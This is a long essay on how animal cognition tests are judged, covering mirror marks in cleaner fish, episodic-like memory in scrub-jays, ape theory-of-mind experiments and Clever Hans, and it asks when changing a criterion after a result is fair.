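In Hakai Magazine's *Is This Fish Self-Aware?*, Gallup accepts only chimpanzees, orangutans and humans as having passed the test. He objects that the team made its marks look like parasites, which cleaner wrasse are innately preoccupied with. He suggested to National Geographic that a scraping fish might be trying to alert "the other fish" in the mirror to a parasite on its throat. In *Self-Recognition in Animals*, Gallup and Anderson (2020) concluded that only humans and some great apes had shown convincing evidence of self-recognition. They asked for repeated studies, preferably from different laboratories, in which a reasonable number of individuals pass, and for further experiments to rule out other explanations.

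This gave the fish team a published list to work from. Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022), in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, began by having new experimenters repeat the test on eight new fish, this time with throat-scraping as the measure from the start. All eight scraped at a brown mark when they could see the mirror, and none did so without it. Six more fish were given green, blue and brown marks in turn, and all six scraped only at the brown one. In total, all 14 fish scraped at brown marks, which removes the worry that the earlier result came from three unusual fish.

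Other experiments tested particular objections. When the team injected the plastic about three millimetres deep, fish scraped equally often with and without a mirror, which suggests that fish scrape at an irritating mark whether or not they can see it. When six marked fish could see a marked neighbour through glass, none scraped. This is strong evidence against Gallup's suggestion that fish scrape to alert others, because they should then have scraped here. Gallup and Anderson had also pointed out that rhesus monkeys used to a mirror become aggressive again when someone moves it. Six wrasse did not become aggressive again when their mirror was moved, though the team admitted that the fish might have grown used to one particular "other fish".

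The coloured marks narrow de Waal's objection but don't remove it. A blue injection should feel much like a brown one, so a faint sensation plus any visible spot is not enough to cause scraping. But a faint sensation plus a spot that looks like a parasite might be enough. To rule that out, experimenters would need a brown mark that the fish cannot feel.

The team later found a way to do this with photographs. In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* (2023), all ten fish passed the usual test. *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* (Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary, 2025) reports that the researchers then showed unmarked fish still photographs with a brown spot added to the throat. The fish scraped their own throats if the photograph showed themselves and they already had experience with a mirror, but not if it showed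 a stranger. This result is the best answer so far to the felt-mark objection. It also shows that the fish do not need to see the image moving with them.

### Fish that had never seen a mirror

In a 2022 study, Kohda and his co-authors expected fish without mirror experience to scrape little or not at all, because Gallup's inexperienced chimpanzees had ignored their marks. But five of the nine fish scraped within two hours, though later and less often than experienced fish. The team wrote that sceptics would take this as a sign that scraping does not depend on self-recognition, and that the data could support either side. They also noted that the chimpanzee result was a weak basis for comparison, since Gallup had tested only two inexperienced animals, for 30 minutes.

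Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, repeated much the same experiment with nine new fish and watched them more closely. Six scraped within two hours, the quickest after about half an hour. This time they presented the speed as direct evidence that the fish were self-aware before they first saw a mirror. They argued that associative learning would take longer, and that people who have grown up without mirrors also recognise themselves within minutes.

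The two results are almost the same, but a finding that seemed like a problem in 2022 became the main evidence in 2025. The argument from speed is somewhat persuasive, especially now that the photographs have made a simple reflex a less likely explanation. But nobody had specified in advance how fast would be too fast for learning to explain the result.

Sogawa's team also reinterpreted the odd movements seen in earlier studies. In their study, the fish dashed along the glass mostly in the days after the first scrape, so the team concluded that these fish had already recognised themselves and were exploring the mirror. They now considered contingency testing to be a short period when the fish gazed at the reflection and lined up with it. If they are right, de Waal was right in 2019 to doubt that the upside-down swimming was contingency testing.

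Over six years the group has moved from saying that a pass does not show self-awareness to saying that it does, in fish and probably in most vertebrates. Their main reason is the photographs, which they take to show that a wrasse has a mental image of its own face. A sceptic can accept this and still doubt that the fish is self-aware, since it might learn that a spot on that face goes with a spot on its own throat without thinking of itself. All the wrasse experiments described here also come from one group in Osaka, so Gallup and Anderson's request for experiments by other laboratories has not yet been met.

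The group now suspects that many species failed the test because the mark meant nothing to them, as the blue and green marks apparently meant nothing to the wrasse. It also proposes that any animal able to use a mirror as a tool has probably recognised itself already, which would include pigs and rhesus monkeys. An experiment with common marmosets challenges this idea. The marmosets could use a mirror to find hidden food, but when experimenters marked them with a dot of chocolate cream, which marmosets love, they tried to eat it off the mirror.

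## Can an ability be redefined so that it can be tested?

Self-awareness is hard to test partly because nobody can observe it directly. Researchers studying memory and teaching in animals had the same difficulty, so they redefined each ability in terms of behaviour. The memory researchers gave their version a new name, while those studying teaching kept the old word.

### What Tulving added

In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic memory (memory for events in one's own life) from semantic memory (general knowledge). He wrote that the episodic system "receives and stores information about temporally dated episodes or events" and about how they relate in time and space. This wording doesn't require conscious experience, so an animal could meet the definition by remembering what happened, where and when.

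Renoult and Rugg, in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*, trace how Tulving changed his definition of episodic memory. In a 1983 book he made the awareness of remembering a fundamental part of it. In 1985 he called this "autonoetic awareness", the sense of travelling back in time to relive an event, and held that it was necessary for episodic memory and unique to humans. The main evidence that people relive events is that they say so. Animals can't, so no experiment on them could meet the new requirement.

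Tulving had added this requirement more than a decade before any animal met his original definition, and he had reasons from research on people, although the change looks like goalpost shifting. Tulving (2002) admits in *Episodic Memory* that he once assumed list-learning experiments tested episodic memory. Later work showed that someone can correctly recognise a word from a list without remembering seeing it there. He also describes K.C., who lost all memory of the events of his life after a motorcycle accident. K.C. knew that his parents owned a summer cottage, could find it on a map and knew that he had spent a lot of time there, but he could not recollect anything that had happened to him there. A definition that mentions only information does not easily distinguish the knowledge K.C. kept from the recollection he lost.

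### Worms, peanuts and a weaker word

Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson returned to the 1972 wording for their 1998 experiment with scrub-jays, which hide food and recover it later. They gave the birds sand-filled ice-cube trays, each surrounded by a different arrangement of Lego bricks. A bird hid either peanuts or wax-moth larvae ("worms") in one half of a tray, and the other food in the other half 120 hours later. Four hours after that, it could search both halves. The worms had been in the sand for 4 or 124 hours by then. Jays prefer worms to peanuts, but only while the worms are fresh.

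During training, birds in the "Degrade" group learned that worms rot over the longer interval. Birds in the "Replenish" group didn't learn this, because the experimenters put in fresh worms just before recovery. On the test trials, the experimenters removed all the food and replaced the sand so that the birds couldn't see or smell any food. Four of the five Degrade birds in the analysis searched the worm side first after 4 hours, and all five searched the peanut side first after 124 hours. The Replenish birds always started on the worm side, so forgetting where the worms were probably doesn't explain the Degrade birds' switch to the peanut side.

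Clayton and Dickinson called this "episodic-like memory" because the birds' behaviour could not show whether they relived the event. Davies and Clayton (2024), in *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, give the three criteria that Clayton and her colleagues later set out for it:

- **Content:** the animal recalls what happened, where and when.
- **Structure:** these three form a single memory, so the animal can tell apart two events that differ only in when they happened.
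- **Flexibility:** the memory is not tied to one use. Scrub-jays, for example, could combine a memory of hiding food with something they learned only afterwards about how fast it rots.

The jays met all three across several experiments. Most studies of other species have tested only the first.

The "-like" in "episodic-like memory" can mean two things. Davies and Clayton use it mainly to indicate that the evidence is behavioural, so researchers do not know what the experience was like, if there was one. In this sense, people who take the same kind of test have episodic-like memory too. But "-like" can also suggest a lesser ability. Tulving took it this way in 2002, when he described the jays as an interesting case of learning from past events without autonoetic awareness. The experiment doesn't support that description, because it provides no evidence about whether the jays have this awareness.

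### Did the jays have to look back?

The new definition removed the objection about consciousness, but critics could still object that the jays might have learned a simple rule, to look for worms after a short wait and avoid them after a long one, without remembering anything in the relevant sense. Dekleva, Dufour and colleagues (2011), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task but Find Rewards*, explain that Clayton's team addressed this by adding a third food and a third interval, and the jays still searched appropriately. Chimpanzees failed a similar task that Dekleva's team gave them. They couldn't even find the baited cups after 15 minutes, so the researchers suspected that the task was too complicated and did not conclude that chimpanzees lack episodic-like memory.

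The psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis suggested another explanation: the jays' memory for worms starts out strong and then fades. A bird that had forgotten where the worms were would search at random and often end up among the peanuts. The Replenish group is fairly good evidence against this, since its birds still went to the worms after 124 hours. Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025), in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, tested the idea more directly by adding two trays in which the birds could not hide anything. If memory had faded, searches after the long delay should spread to these trays too.

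Only four of their eleven birds completed both tests. In the first three minutes after the long delay, the birds searched the pine-nut tray more than they had after the short delay, but they did not search the two extra trays more, which counts against the fading account. Their first searches fit that account better: one bird went to the pine nuts, one to the worms and two to the extra trays. Most of the comparisons were not statistically significant. The researchers say the results add confidence in the earlier findings, but results from four birds can't add much.

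Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, makes the more basic objection that knowing what happened, where and when is neither sufficient nor necessary for episodic memory. He knows what happened in Philadelphia on 4 July 1776 but doesn't remember it, and he might vividly remember meeting someone but have no idea where or when. Repeated training adds to the problem, because an animal that expects a test can keep track of where the good food is without thinking back to the day it hid it.

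*Measuring episodic memory and mental time travel* (Collaro, Barton and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on people that shows this is a real problem. Participants looked at two scenes containing the same objects in different positions. When asked which background had gone with an object in a given position, they did better than chance only if they reported remembering the scene. When the backgrounds were plain, they had to say whether they had seen the arrangement in the first scene or the second. Here they beat chance even when they said they just knew the answer, perhaps because they took a weaker memory to be an older one. Asking about the occasion therefore seems to be a better test than asking about the time. Rats can do a version of the background task, since they spend longer on an object whose position is new for that setting.

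Zentall proposes asking an animal an unexpected question about something it had no reason to memorise, as when someone asks what you had for dinner last night. In one of his experiments, pigeons learned to peck a red light if they had just eaten and a green light if they had not. When the lights later appeared without warning during a different task, the pigeons answered correctly over 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is weak evidence because the lights appeared immediately after the food, so a pigeon that had merely learned to peck red after eating would also answer correctly.

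A study of seven Eurasian jays is more convincing. Davies, Garcia-Pelegrin and Clayton (2024), in *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) show episodic-like memory through the incidental encoding*, first taught the birds to find a mealworm under one of four identical cups by remembering the cup's position. They then used cups with distinctive markings, which the birds did not need in order to find the food. On each test trial the experimenter put food under one cup while the bird watched, took the bird away for ten minutes, and in that time removed the food and rearranged the cups in a new place, so only the markings could identify the right cup. The jays chose the right cup significantly more often than the one time in four expected by chance. When the researchers later ran a task in which only the markings led to food, the birds kept choosing by position, which suggests that they had not started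 paying attention to the markings during the practice trials just before the test.

### The spoon test

Sceptics had also become interested in the future. Suddendorf and Corballis, in *The evolution of foresight*, argue that memory is an advantage only if it contributes to future survival, and that episodic memory offers the most flexible way to anticipate the future. Some people with amnesia can neither remember their past nor imagine their future. If the two abilities occur together, evidence of foresight in an animal would be indirect evidence that it can relive the past.

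Tulving proposed a test of this kind in 2005. It comes from an Estonian children's story about a girl who dreams of a party where she can't eat the chocolate pudding because she has no spoon. The next night she takes a spoon to bed. According to *Time in mind* (Pendleton and Clayton, 2026), a subject passes the "spoon test" by drawing on a specific past episode and acting now to prepare for a need that will arise in a different place or context. Renoult and Rugg note that Tulving intended it as a test of autonoetic awareness that animals could take. This was a concession, because his definition had otherwise given animals no way to qualify.

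Several experiments seemed to show this kind of planning. Scrub-jays stored food where there had been no breakfast, and both they and Eurasian jays appeared to store food for a future appetite that differed from their present one. According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, Suddendorf and Corballis objected that the scrub-jays had not preferred to store the food that would become more desirable. Apes chose tools and kept them for later, but Davies and Clayton say that these studies lacked adequate controls for simple association. An ape may pick a tool because it has brought food before, without thinking about the future.

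This objection applies to children too. Collaro and colleagues report that four-year-olds can pass the usual spoon test, in which they choose an object that will solve a problem they met earlier in another room. In a harder version, both objects had led to a reward but only one was still useful. Children aged five and over chose correctly more often than chance, while three- and four-year-olds did not. So some of the younger children who pass the usual version may simply be choosing an object they associate with a reward.

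Clayton and Suddendorf, who had been on opposite sides of the debate, eventually helped design a preregistered spoon test for New Caledonian crows. The crows used what they had learned earlier to prepare for different possible futures. Davies and Clayton consider this and related work on the crow family the strongest evidence of planning in animals, though Clayton is reviewing her own experiment. Both describe the wider field as highly controversial.

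Even if a crow clearly passed the spoon test, that would not show that it relives its past. Renoult and Rugg quote Tulving, also writing in 2005, as saying that semantic memory too allows an individual "to construct possible future worlds". So on his own theory, an animal might plan from general knowledge without imagining itself in the future. The spoon test is a good test of foresight, but much less clearly a test of autonoetic awareness.

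Davies and Clayton consider the evidence on episodic-like memory mixed. Much of it comes from tasks involving food, whereas people can remember almost any kind of event. They also point out that people fail some of these tasks, and that a person's score on one does not necessarily predict their score on another. Gentry and Buckner (2024), in *Transitional gradation and the distinction between episodic and semantic memory*, describe the argument over conscious experience as a stalemate. They think the line between episodic and semantic memory is arbitrary because memories of single events gradually turn into general knowledge. For instance, a person's memory of family holiday dinners may combine dinners from many years. If they are right, it makes more sense to ask which features a jay's memory shares with ours than whether the jay has episodic memory.

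### When ants became teachers

People usually assume that a teacher knows what the pupil lacks and intends to supply it. Such knowledge and intentions are hard to observe in an animal. In 1992 the biologists Tim Caro and Marc Hauser proposed a definition of teaching based only on what the teacher does and how it affects the pupil. The teacher may encourage or punish the pupil, give it experience or set an example, but the teacher's behaviour must also meet three conditions. In 2006 one team reported that wild meerkats met them, and another reported the same for a species of rock ant.

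| Condition | What it excludes | Meerkats | Ants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher changes its behaviour only when a naive observer is present | An expert that does what it would have done anyway while another animal watches | Adults bring scorpions to begging pups, mostly dead ones at first and more live ones as the pups grow | An ant that knows where food is leads another there, and waits for it to catch up |
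| The teacher pays a cost, or at least gets no immediate benefit | Joint activities that reward the expert at once | Adults give up food and spend time watching the pups handle it | The leader would get to the food faster alone |
| The pupil learns sooner or more efficiently than it otherwise would, or learns something it otherwise would not | Help that teaches nothing, such as simply feeding the young | Pups that practised on live scorpions became better at handling them than pups given dead ones | Followers find the food sooner than ants searching alone |

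Neither case requires the teacher to know what its pupil knows. When the researchers played recordings of older pups' begging calls to meerkat groups with young pups, the adults brought more live prey. They were responding to the calls rather than to how well the pups could handle a scorpion.

Critics replied that a definition that includes ants no longer captures what people mean by teaching. The psychologist David Premack argued in 2007 that meerkats teach their young only how to deal with food, whereas people can teach almost anything. Others thought that an ant that shows another the way to food is telling it something rather than teaching it. The definition is also too strict in some cases, since it implies that a lecturer whose students learn nothing has not taught.

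These objections do not show that the ants failed. As with the Winograd questions, someone who had always thought that teaching requires intention can defend these objections more easily than someone who accepted the 1992 definition until ants met it.

### Two ways to define away the mind

The definitions of teaching and episodic-like memory both leave out what goes on in the animal's mind, but a positive result is much more secure for teaching. Caro and Hauser define teaching by its circumstances and effects, so an ant that leads by reflex still teaches, and finding a simpler mechanism wouldn't overturn the result. Definitions of AGI that mention only what a system can do have the same advantage. Researchers use tests of episodic-like memory, however, as evidence for a particular kind of remembering. That evidence is weaker if a jay could find its worms in some other way, which is why researchers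 are still adding controls more than 25 years later.

Someone who hears that ants teach may overestimate them by imagining an ant that understands what its pupil needs to learn. The term "episodic-like" avoids this problem by making it clear that the claim falls short of full episodic memory. But as long as episodic memory requires conscious reliving, and nobody agrees on what behaviour would show it, jays can't be credited with episodic memory however well they do on tests. If they do relive their past, "episodic-like" will keep understating what they can do.

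## What happened when a sceptic named the deciding test in advance?

In the disputes over signing apes, mirrors and jays, critics mostly explained what was wrong with a test after an animal had passed it. But two prominent sceptics proposed a test in advance in the dispute over whether apes understand that others have minds. In 1998 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes described an experiment that she thought could produce better evidence than any earlier one, and Daniel Povinelli later proposed his own version. In 2019 a team reported that great apes had passed a test of this kind, and Povinelli rejected the result.

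### Reading minds or reading behaviour

In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a "theory of mind", the ability to attribute mental states, such as wanting and knowing, to oneself and others. The rival account is that apes predict what others will do from rules about behaviour. A chimpanzee that has often watched others go for food in front of them can expect another chimpanzee to do the same, without any idea that the other chimpanzee sees the food.

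Early experiments could not separate the two accounts. Woodruff and Premack used one trainer dressed in green, who shared any food he found, and one in white, who kept it. The chimpanzees learned to point the trainer in white towards the empty container. They may have been deceiving him, or, as Heyes (2014) explains in *Animal mindreading*, they may only have learned which way to point when the trainer wore white.

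Povinelli and colleagues tried to design a better test in 1990. Two chimpanzees learned to take advice from a person who had watched someone hide food, rather than from a person who had been out of the room. Then both people stayed in the room, but one had a bag over his head. Over 30 trials, the chimpanzees preferred the person without the bag. But they did no better than chance in the first five, so they may simply have learned during the trials to avoid the person with the bag.

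### The goggles test

Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, reviewed this literature and argued that chance or responses to observable cues could explain every result. She then proposed an experiment of her own and invited other researchers to find its flaws. It had three stages:

1. Chimpanzees try on two pairs of goggles, one with red rims and one with blue. One pair is see-through and the other is opaque, but from a distance only the rims look different. The chimpanzees never see anyone else wearing them.
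2. The chimpanzees learn to choose the container indicated by a person who watched the food being hidden, rather than by a person who was out of the room.
3. On occasional test trials both people stay in the room, each wearing one of the pairs. The experimenter does not consistently reward the right choice, so the chimpanzees cannot learn the answer during the test.

A chimpanzee in the third stage has no rule about how people in red goggles behave, because it has never watched anyone wearing them. It also cannot see the wearers' eyes. Only its own memory of being able to see through one pair of goggles and not the other could guide it to the right person. Heyes added that screens could be used instead if chimpanzees disliked wearing goggles.

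In the same issue of the journal, Gergely Csibra objected that the test was too strong and too weak. It was too strong because an animal might understand other minds without thinking about its own experience in the same way. It was too weak because a chimpanzee might know only the physical conditions for seeing, much as a person knows which objects a camera can "see", without realising that someone who sees the food then knows where it is. Heyes accepted that a pass would show an understanding of seeing but not of belief. Two other commentators had already tried the test on children, and many of those who passed other theory-of-mind tests failed this one, so a failure by chimpanzees would have been weak evidence that they lacked a theory of mind.

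Heyes also wrote down in advance what passing the test would mean. She did not believe that a single experiment could be decisive, expected a pass to prompt new explanations that did not involve mental states, and said that the progress would be small.

In 2004, Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk made a bolder claim about their version of the test. A chimpanzee first wears two buckets of different colours or shapes, one with a see-through visor and one with an opaque visor. It then begs for food from one of two people wearing the buckets. Povinelli and Vonk wrote that "by definition" a system that knows only about behaviour would have no information to guide it to the person who can see.

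### The poison berry

Andrews (2005), in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, argued that Povinelli and Vonk's criticism of other experiments also applied to their own test. A chimpanzee wearing the opaque bucket might learn that it bumps into things and cannot pick up what it wants. It could then avoid begging from anyone wearing that bucket because such a person cannot do things. Generalising from oneself to others need not involve thoughts about minds. For example, someone who gets sick from a poison berry can predict that it will make others sick too.

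Vonk replied that the opaque bucket does not restrict a chimpanzee's movements, so the chimpanzee would not learn this. Andrews answered that a chimpanzee that could do everything with the bucket on would have no reason to think that a person wearing it could not hand over food. This does not quite follow, since a chimpanzee could notice that it sees nothing inside the bucket and know from other occasions that people who cannot see it ignore its begging. But Andrews had shown that a chimpanzee might make the right choice without thinking about seeing.

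Andrews also pointed out that the same suspicion would undermine a standard test for children. In that test, a puppet called Maxi leaves his chocolate in a box, and his mother moves it to a cupboard while he is away. Children who say that Maxi will look in the box get credit for understanding false beliefs, but they could be using the rule that people look for things where they left them. She concluded that researchers should not demand more of chimpanzees than of children.

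### Results before 2019

Few people ran the test at first. Vonk and Povinelli reported a pilot in 2011 with two or three chimpanzees and found no evidence of mind-reading. By 2015 the results were mixed. Chimpanzees did not prefer to beg from a person in a see-through visor or mask, or follow that person's gaze more. But when competing with a person for food, they tried to steal from behind a screen they knew was opaque rather than an identical-looking one they had seen through. So apes had already passed one version of the test, though not the begging version that Povinelli and Vonk preferred.

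In 2016 Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and their colleagues tested whether apes understand that others can hold false beliefs. Apes had failed several earlier tests of this ability, according to *Theory of mind in animals* (Krupenye and Call, 2019). This time the apes only had to watch videos while a camera tracked their eyes. An actor in a King Kong suit hides a stone in one of two boxes while a man watches. The man leaves, and King Kong takes the stone away. When the man comes back and reaches out between the boxes, he should expect the stone to be where he last saw it. In the second of two experiments, 22 of the 30 apes looked at one of the boxes at this point, and 17 of those 22 looked first at the box where the man had last seen the stone.

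In *Apes Submentalise* (2017), Heyes praised the eye-tracking but suggested that the apes might have been responding to colours and shapes. The man wore a bright green shirt, and seeing it again could have reminded the apes where the stone was when they last saw green. She proposed showing them the same movements with coloured shapes in place of the actors.

Krupenye, Kano and colleagues ran this control after discussing the details with Heyes, and reported it in *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis* (2017). Of 43 apes, 22 looked at one of the boxes, and 14 of those looked first at the box that had held the stone when the green shape was last present. A split this uneven would be fairly common if the apes were looking at random (P = 0.28), so the team found no evidence for her explanation.

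The control is less conclusive than it sounds, because 14 out of 22 is not very different from 17 out of 22. A Fisher's exact test comparing the two gives a P of about 0.5, though this ignores the fact that 26 of the apes took part in both studies. The share of apes that looked at either box fell from 73% to 51%, but they may just have found the shapes less interesting.

Better support came from *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017), in which apes could help a man who was trying to open a box. When he wrongly believed his object was inside, the apes tended to choose the other box, where it really was, but when he didn't know where it was, they chose at random.

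### The barrier experiment

Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, combined the goggles idea with the King Kong video. They randomly divided 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans into two groups. An experimenter showed each ape a white cloth barrier for about five minutes, moving food and objects behind it, and gave a short reminder on the day of the test. The cloth was see-through at close range for 24 apes and opaque for the other 23, but the two barriers looked the same from further away.

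All the apes then watched the same video. King Kong hides an object in one box while the man watches. The man hurries behind the barrier, with his legs showing below it. King Kong moves the object to the second box and then takes it away. The man comes out and reaches between the two boxes for six seconds. An ape that thinks the barrier is opaque should expect him to search the first box, but one that thinks it is see-through should not, because the man would have seen King Kong take the object away.

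Andrews's objection is weaker here than against the bucket experiment. The apes wore nothing and did nothing behind the barrier, so they had little chance to learn that it gets in the way of acting. The team also addressed several criticisms Heyes had made of a similar experiment on infants. They used unfamiliar cloth, had the same experimenter perform the same actions for both groups, and found that the groups paid similar attention to the video.

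Whether the apes passed depends on the measure. The two groups did not differ significantly in which box they looked at first (P = 0.46). Each ape also got a looking-time score, which was the time it spent looking at the first box minus the time it spent looking at the second, divided by the total. On this score the opaque group favoured the first box more than the see-through group did (P = 0.033). Only 30 apes had a score, because ten in the opaque group and seven in the see-through group looked at neither box.

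A test is easier to pass by luck if success on either of two measures counts. With one measure and the usual threshold of 0.05, apes that took no account of the barrier would still appear to pass 5% of the time. With two, this rises to almost 10% if the measures are independent, and by less if they are related, as these were. The simplest correction is to halve the threshold to 0.025, which the looking-time score narrowly misses. If the apes had to succeed on both measures, or on first looks alone, they clearly failed.

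Kano and colleagues predicted that looking would differ between the groups, but they did not name one measure as decisive. They had some reason to trust the looking-time score more, because it had given more consistent results in studies of people. But in 2016 the apes' first looks had also supported the team's conclusion. Heyes's original design would have left less room for this problem, because it recorded a single choice of container.

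The team also dropped a black barrier partway through, because one chimpanzee was afraid of it and its see-through version was harder to see through than the white one. These reasons are sensible, but this was one more decision made during the experiment. Overall, the experiment is modest evidence that apes used their own experience of the barrier.

No independent laboratory seems to have repeated the experiment. The opaque group partly repeats the 2016 study. After the researchers excluded three apes that had seen the matching version of the earlier video, the other 11 with scores still favoured the first box (P = 0.032). But the comparison between the two barriers, which is the purpose of a goggles test, comes from one experiment.

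A press release from Kyoto University (2019) quoted Kano as saying that apes "actually passed this difficult test", and reported that the findings ruled out a purely behavioural explanation. The researchers were more careful in the paper, where they conceded that the apes might have learned only whether the barrier blocks a line of sight. They also suggested testing whether apes can follow someone's mistake about what an object is, since a simpler system that tracks only where someone last encountered an object should fail that test.

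### Povinelli's reply, step by step

Henley and Povinelli (2020), in *Seeing Through &lt;seeing through&gt;*, based a refutation on the line-of-sight explanation. They wrote out the reasoning they thought Kano's team was attributing to an ape, then deleted every step that referred to seeing. They did this only for the see-through group, but wrote that the same treatment would work for the other group. In the table, P marks a premise and C a conclusion.

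| Step | The ape's supposed reasoning | Kept or deleted |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | When objects pass behind the white curtain, it does not block the line between them and things in front | Kept |
| C1 | The white curtain does not block lines | Kept |
| C2 | The white curtain is see-through | Deleted |
| P2 | The white curtain is now over there | Kept |
| P3 | The man is behind it | Kept |
| P4 | I cannot see the man right now | Deleted |
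| P5 | The curtain does not block the line between the man and things on the other side | Kept |
| C3 | The man can see where the object went | Deleted |
| C4a | The man will go to the last place where the object was put | Kept |
| C4b | He will do so because he saw it put there | Deleted |

Henley and Povinelli argue that the remaining steps are enough to explain where the apes looked, so there is no need to suppose that apes think about seeing.

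As written, these steps wrongly predict where the see-through group looked. King Kong last puts the object in the second box, so by C4a these apes should have looked there, but they showed no significant preference for either box. The argument is easy to repair by supposing that apes expect people to search wherever they last had an unblocked line to an object. The opaque group should then look at the first box. The see-through group should favour neither, because the man had an unblocked line to the object as it left. Kano and colleagues had already described almost the same rule.

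The crucial step is P5. In the video the cloth looks solid, so an ape can know P5 only by remembering what it saw through the cloth at close range. Henley and Povinelli point out that the mind-reading explanation also needs P5. They are right, so adding C3 makes no difference to what the ape should do in this experiment. But this shows only that both explanations fit the result, not that apes use the one with fewer steps.

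They also offer an analogy in which an ape looks through an empty frame, and someone then turns the frame edge-on and puts a man on one side and a banana on the other. The ape would not need the idea of seeing to know that nothing stands between the man and the banana. This is true, but apes have watched others move around open spaces all their lives, whereas they had never watched anyone behind the new cloth.

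The same deletions can be made for the bucket test. A chimpanzee could learn that one visor does not block lines, and then beg from the person whose line to the chimpanzee is unblocked. If the 2020 argument is sound, Povinelli and Vonk were wrong in 2004 to say that a chimpanzee limited to facts about behaviour would have no basis for choosing, and their test could not have shown that chimpanzees attribute seeing to others.

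Other experiments might count against the line-of-sight explanation. A person can see something in a mirror without a straight line to it, so Kano and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which chimpanzees gestured to people in mirrors as evidence against that explanation. The philosopher Robert Lurz, who had raised the explanation against the goggles test in 2009, co-authored the study.

A determined critic could invent another rule to cover mirrors. Heyes had proposed a limit on such inventions in 2014, in reply to Lurz and the psychologist Josef Perner, who had made a similar objection. She agreed that an animal could in principle pass the test using a concept of transparency that did not involve seeing. But she would treat this as a serious rival explanation only if its supporters had independent evidence that animals have such a concept, or could outline a feasible experiment to look for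 it.

### Who was bound by the test?

A sceptic who proposes a test does not commit the rest of the field to accepting its result. Lurz, Perner and Andrews had all objected before 2019, so they could discount the barrier result without changing their position. Andrews thought the existing experiments already counted as some evidence, so she was not a sceptic about apes. Csibra, who had objected in 1998, later co-wrote the infant version of the test. This was consistent with his objection, because the test required infants to anticipate a false belief, as he had recommended.

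In 2014 Heyes repeated that a pass would not settle the question but would be "a step in the right direction". She could therefore ask for a replication or a further control, but she could not consistently say that a clear pass would be no evidence.

Povinelli had committed himself to much more. His 2020 objection came after the result, but that alone does not make it unfair, since Andrews and Lurz had made similar points years before. But Andrews published hers in 2005, and Heyes lists a 2007 paper by Penn and Povinelli among those that still recommended a test of this kind. Henley and Povinelli do not mention that Povinelli had proposed one. They cite his 2004 paper with Vonk, and Heyes's 1998 article, among works that found that the argument behind such experiments fails, although both works had proposed the test. Povinelli was entitled to change his mind, but he owed readers an account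 of why his earlier reasoning was wrong, because if a sceptic recommends a test while apes are failing it and rejects it once they pass, the test can only count against them.

By then, Povinelli's doubts went well beyond this experiment. In *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?* (Povinelli, 2020), he asked how likely humans are ever to find out whether other animals engage in higher-order thinking. *Deconstructing the Raven's Theory of Mind* (Kuznar, Pavlic and colleagues, 2020), a paper from his group, criticised a study of ravens. According to *Accepting the Povinelli-Henley Challenge* (Salay, 2022), he and Henley challenged researchers to specify the mechanism that would produce the ability they were testing for. This demand is reasonable, and it applies equally to anyone who says that apes track unblocked lines.

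There is little sign that the barrier experiment changed anyone's mind about apes. Two years later, Laland and Seed were still unconvinced that other primates understand false beliefs. Researchers had changed sides before. Heyes describes Povinelli and the psychologist Andrew Whiten as former believers in chimpanzee mind-reading who became sceptics. Josep Call and Michael Tomasello moved the other way. In the late 1990s they shared the common view that theory of mind might be unique to humans. By 2008, agreement among many different experiments had persuaded them that chimpanzees understand others' goals, perceptions and knowledge, though not their false beliefs. No one had named any of those experiments in advance as decisive. In 2016 Call and Tomasello co-wrote the King Kong study.

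## When is it justified to change a criterion after the result?

An objection can be correct even if someone raises it only after the subject has passed the test, as happened with a horse called Hans. By 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, had spent four years teaching Hans to read, count and do arithmetic. Hans answered by tapping with his right forefoot.

### Clever Hans

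Many people suspected a trick, but Hans also answered other questioners while von Osten was away. In September 1904, thirteen men examined him, including a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf. They found no deliberate signals and no unintentional signals of any kind known at the time. They took no position on whether Hans could think, though many people believed they had said he could.

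*Clever Hans* (1911), by Oskar Pfungst of Stumpf's institute, describes the next experiments. Pfungst alternated ordinary questions with questions that nobody present could answer, for example by showing Hans a number card that no person could see. If Hans was merely tired or upset, he should have done badly on both kinds. Pfungst also fitted Hans with large blinders, so he could hear the questioner but not see him.

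| Test | Correct when a person could help | Correct when nobody could |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Picking out a named word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Tapping a number while wearing blinders | 89% of 56 (questioner in view) | 6% of 35 (questioner out of view) |

Pfungst then worked out what Hans was looking at. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, their heads jerked up a little, and he stopped. Von Osten made these movements without knowing it, and at first so did Pfungst. Once Pfungst learned to control them, he could get any answer he liked. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent over until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20.

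Pfungst was right to tighten the test. The new version was harder to pass by accident but still tested reading and arithmetic. Before the result, almost anyone would have agreed that a horse that stops when a person moves is not adding, and von Osten had told the September examiners that he would accept any precautions they liked. A child who could add would have passed the new test as easily as the old one. Hans could have passed it too, and Pfungst writes that correct answers to questions nobody else could answer would have justified everything von Osten claimed.

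Stumpf then drew too strong a conclusion in the other direction. In December 1904 he took von Osten's failure as support for the old view that animals, at least up to the hoofed mammals, cannot think in concepts. But Hans had found an easier way to earn carrots than learning arithmetic, so his failure to learn it is weak evidence about what a horse could learn.

### Should the simpler explanation come first?

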